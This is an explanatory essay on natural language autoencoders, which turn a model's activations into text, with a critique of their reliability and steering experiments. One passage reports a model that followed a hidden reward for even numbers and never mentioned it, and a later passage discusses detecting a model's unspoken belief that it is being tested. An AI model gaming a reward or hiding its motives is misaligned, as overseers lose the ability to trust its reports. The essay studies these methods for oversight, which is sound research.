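A recent technique describes a model's internal states in text without asking the model anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks at Anthropic to do this. Both networks in a pair start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a short text about them. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from this text alone.

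The pair is trained to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction. To get the usual score, divide this error by the variance of the activations and subtract the result from 1, so an error of 0.3 with a variance of 1 gives a score of 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The resulting texts are the verbalizer's descriptions of the studied model's state, so they are not testimony, though they can read like a model's private thoughts. The verbalizer's training rewards text that helps the reconstructor, even if that text is false or unreadable. The text stays readable because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from this starting point. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, adds that the prompt for these summaries asked the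 other model to imagine a language model's internal processing. That prompt may partly explain why the texts read like private thoughts.

A natural language autoencoder is therefore closer to an automated labelling system, and it makes mistakes. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But they could establish this only for statements about the input, because these can be checked against the input. The same rules may not hold for statements about what the model believes or intends.

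The researchers tested such statements with interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a carrot, and the verbalizer's text at the end of the first line indicated that the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited this text to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. This worked about half the time, usually producing "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme. However, the edited text contained these words, so the steering may have directly made them more likely without changing any plan.

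A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model along the resulting difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering along a random direction did, although the edit did not ask for an odd number. The result is better evidence that the text had captured something about how the model represented its situation.

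The researchers also used the method to look for signs that a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. They acknowledge that they can't observe the model's belief and compare it with the text the method produces, so they checked whether mentions of testing in that text became more or less common when the belief should. The mentions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This held even when the model itself wrote almost nothing about being tested. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of a test.

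The pattern is good evidence that the text reflects something related to testing, but that could be the format or topic of the conversation, as with probes for evaluation awareness. The scoring also makes positive results easier to obtain, because a conversation counts as showing awareness if any one of 50 sampled texts refers to a test. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one text out of 100, about 39 per cent of ordinary conversations would count. The actual error rate seems to be much lower, since only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations counted. Both were about designing evaluations, so the verbalizer may have picked up the subject of the conversation rather than a belief that the model was being tested.
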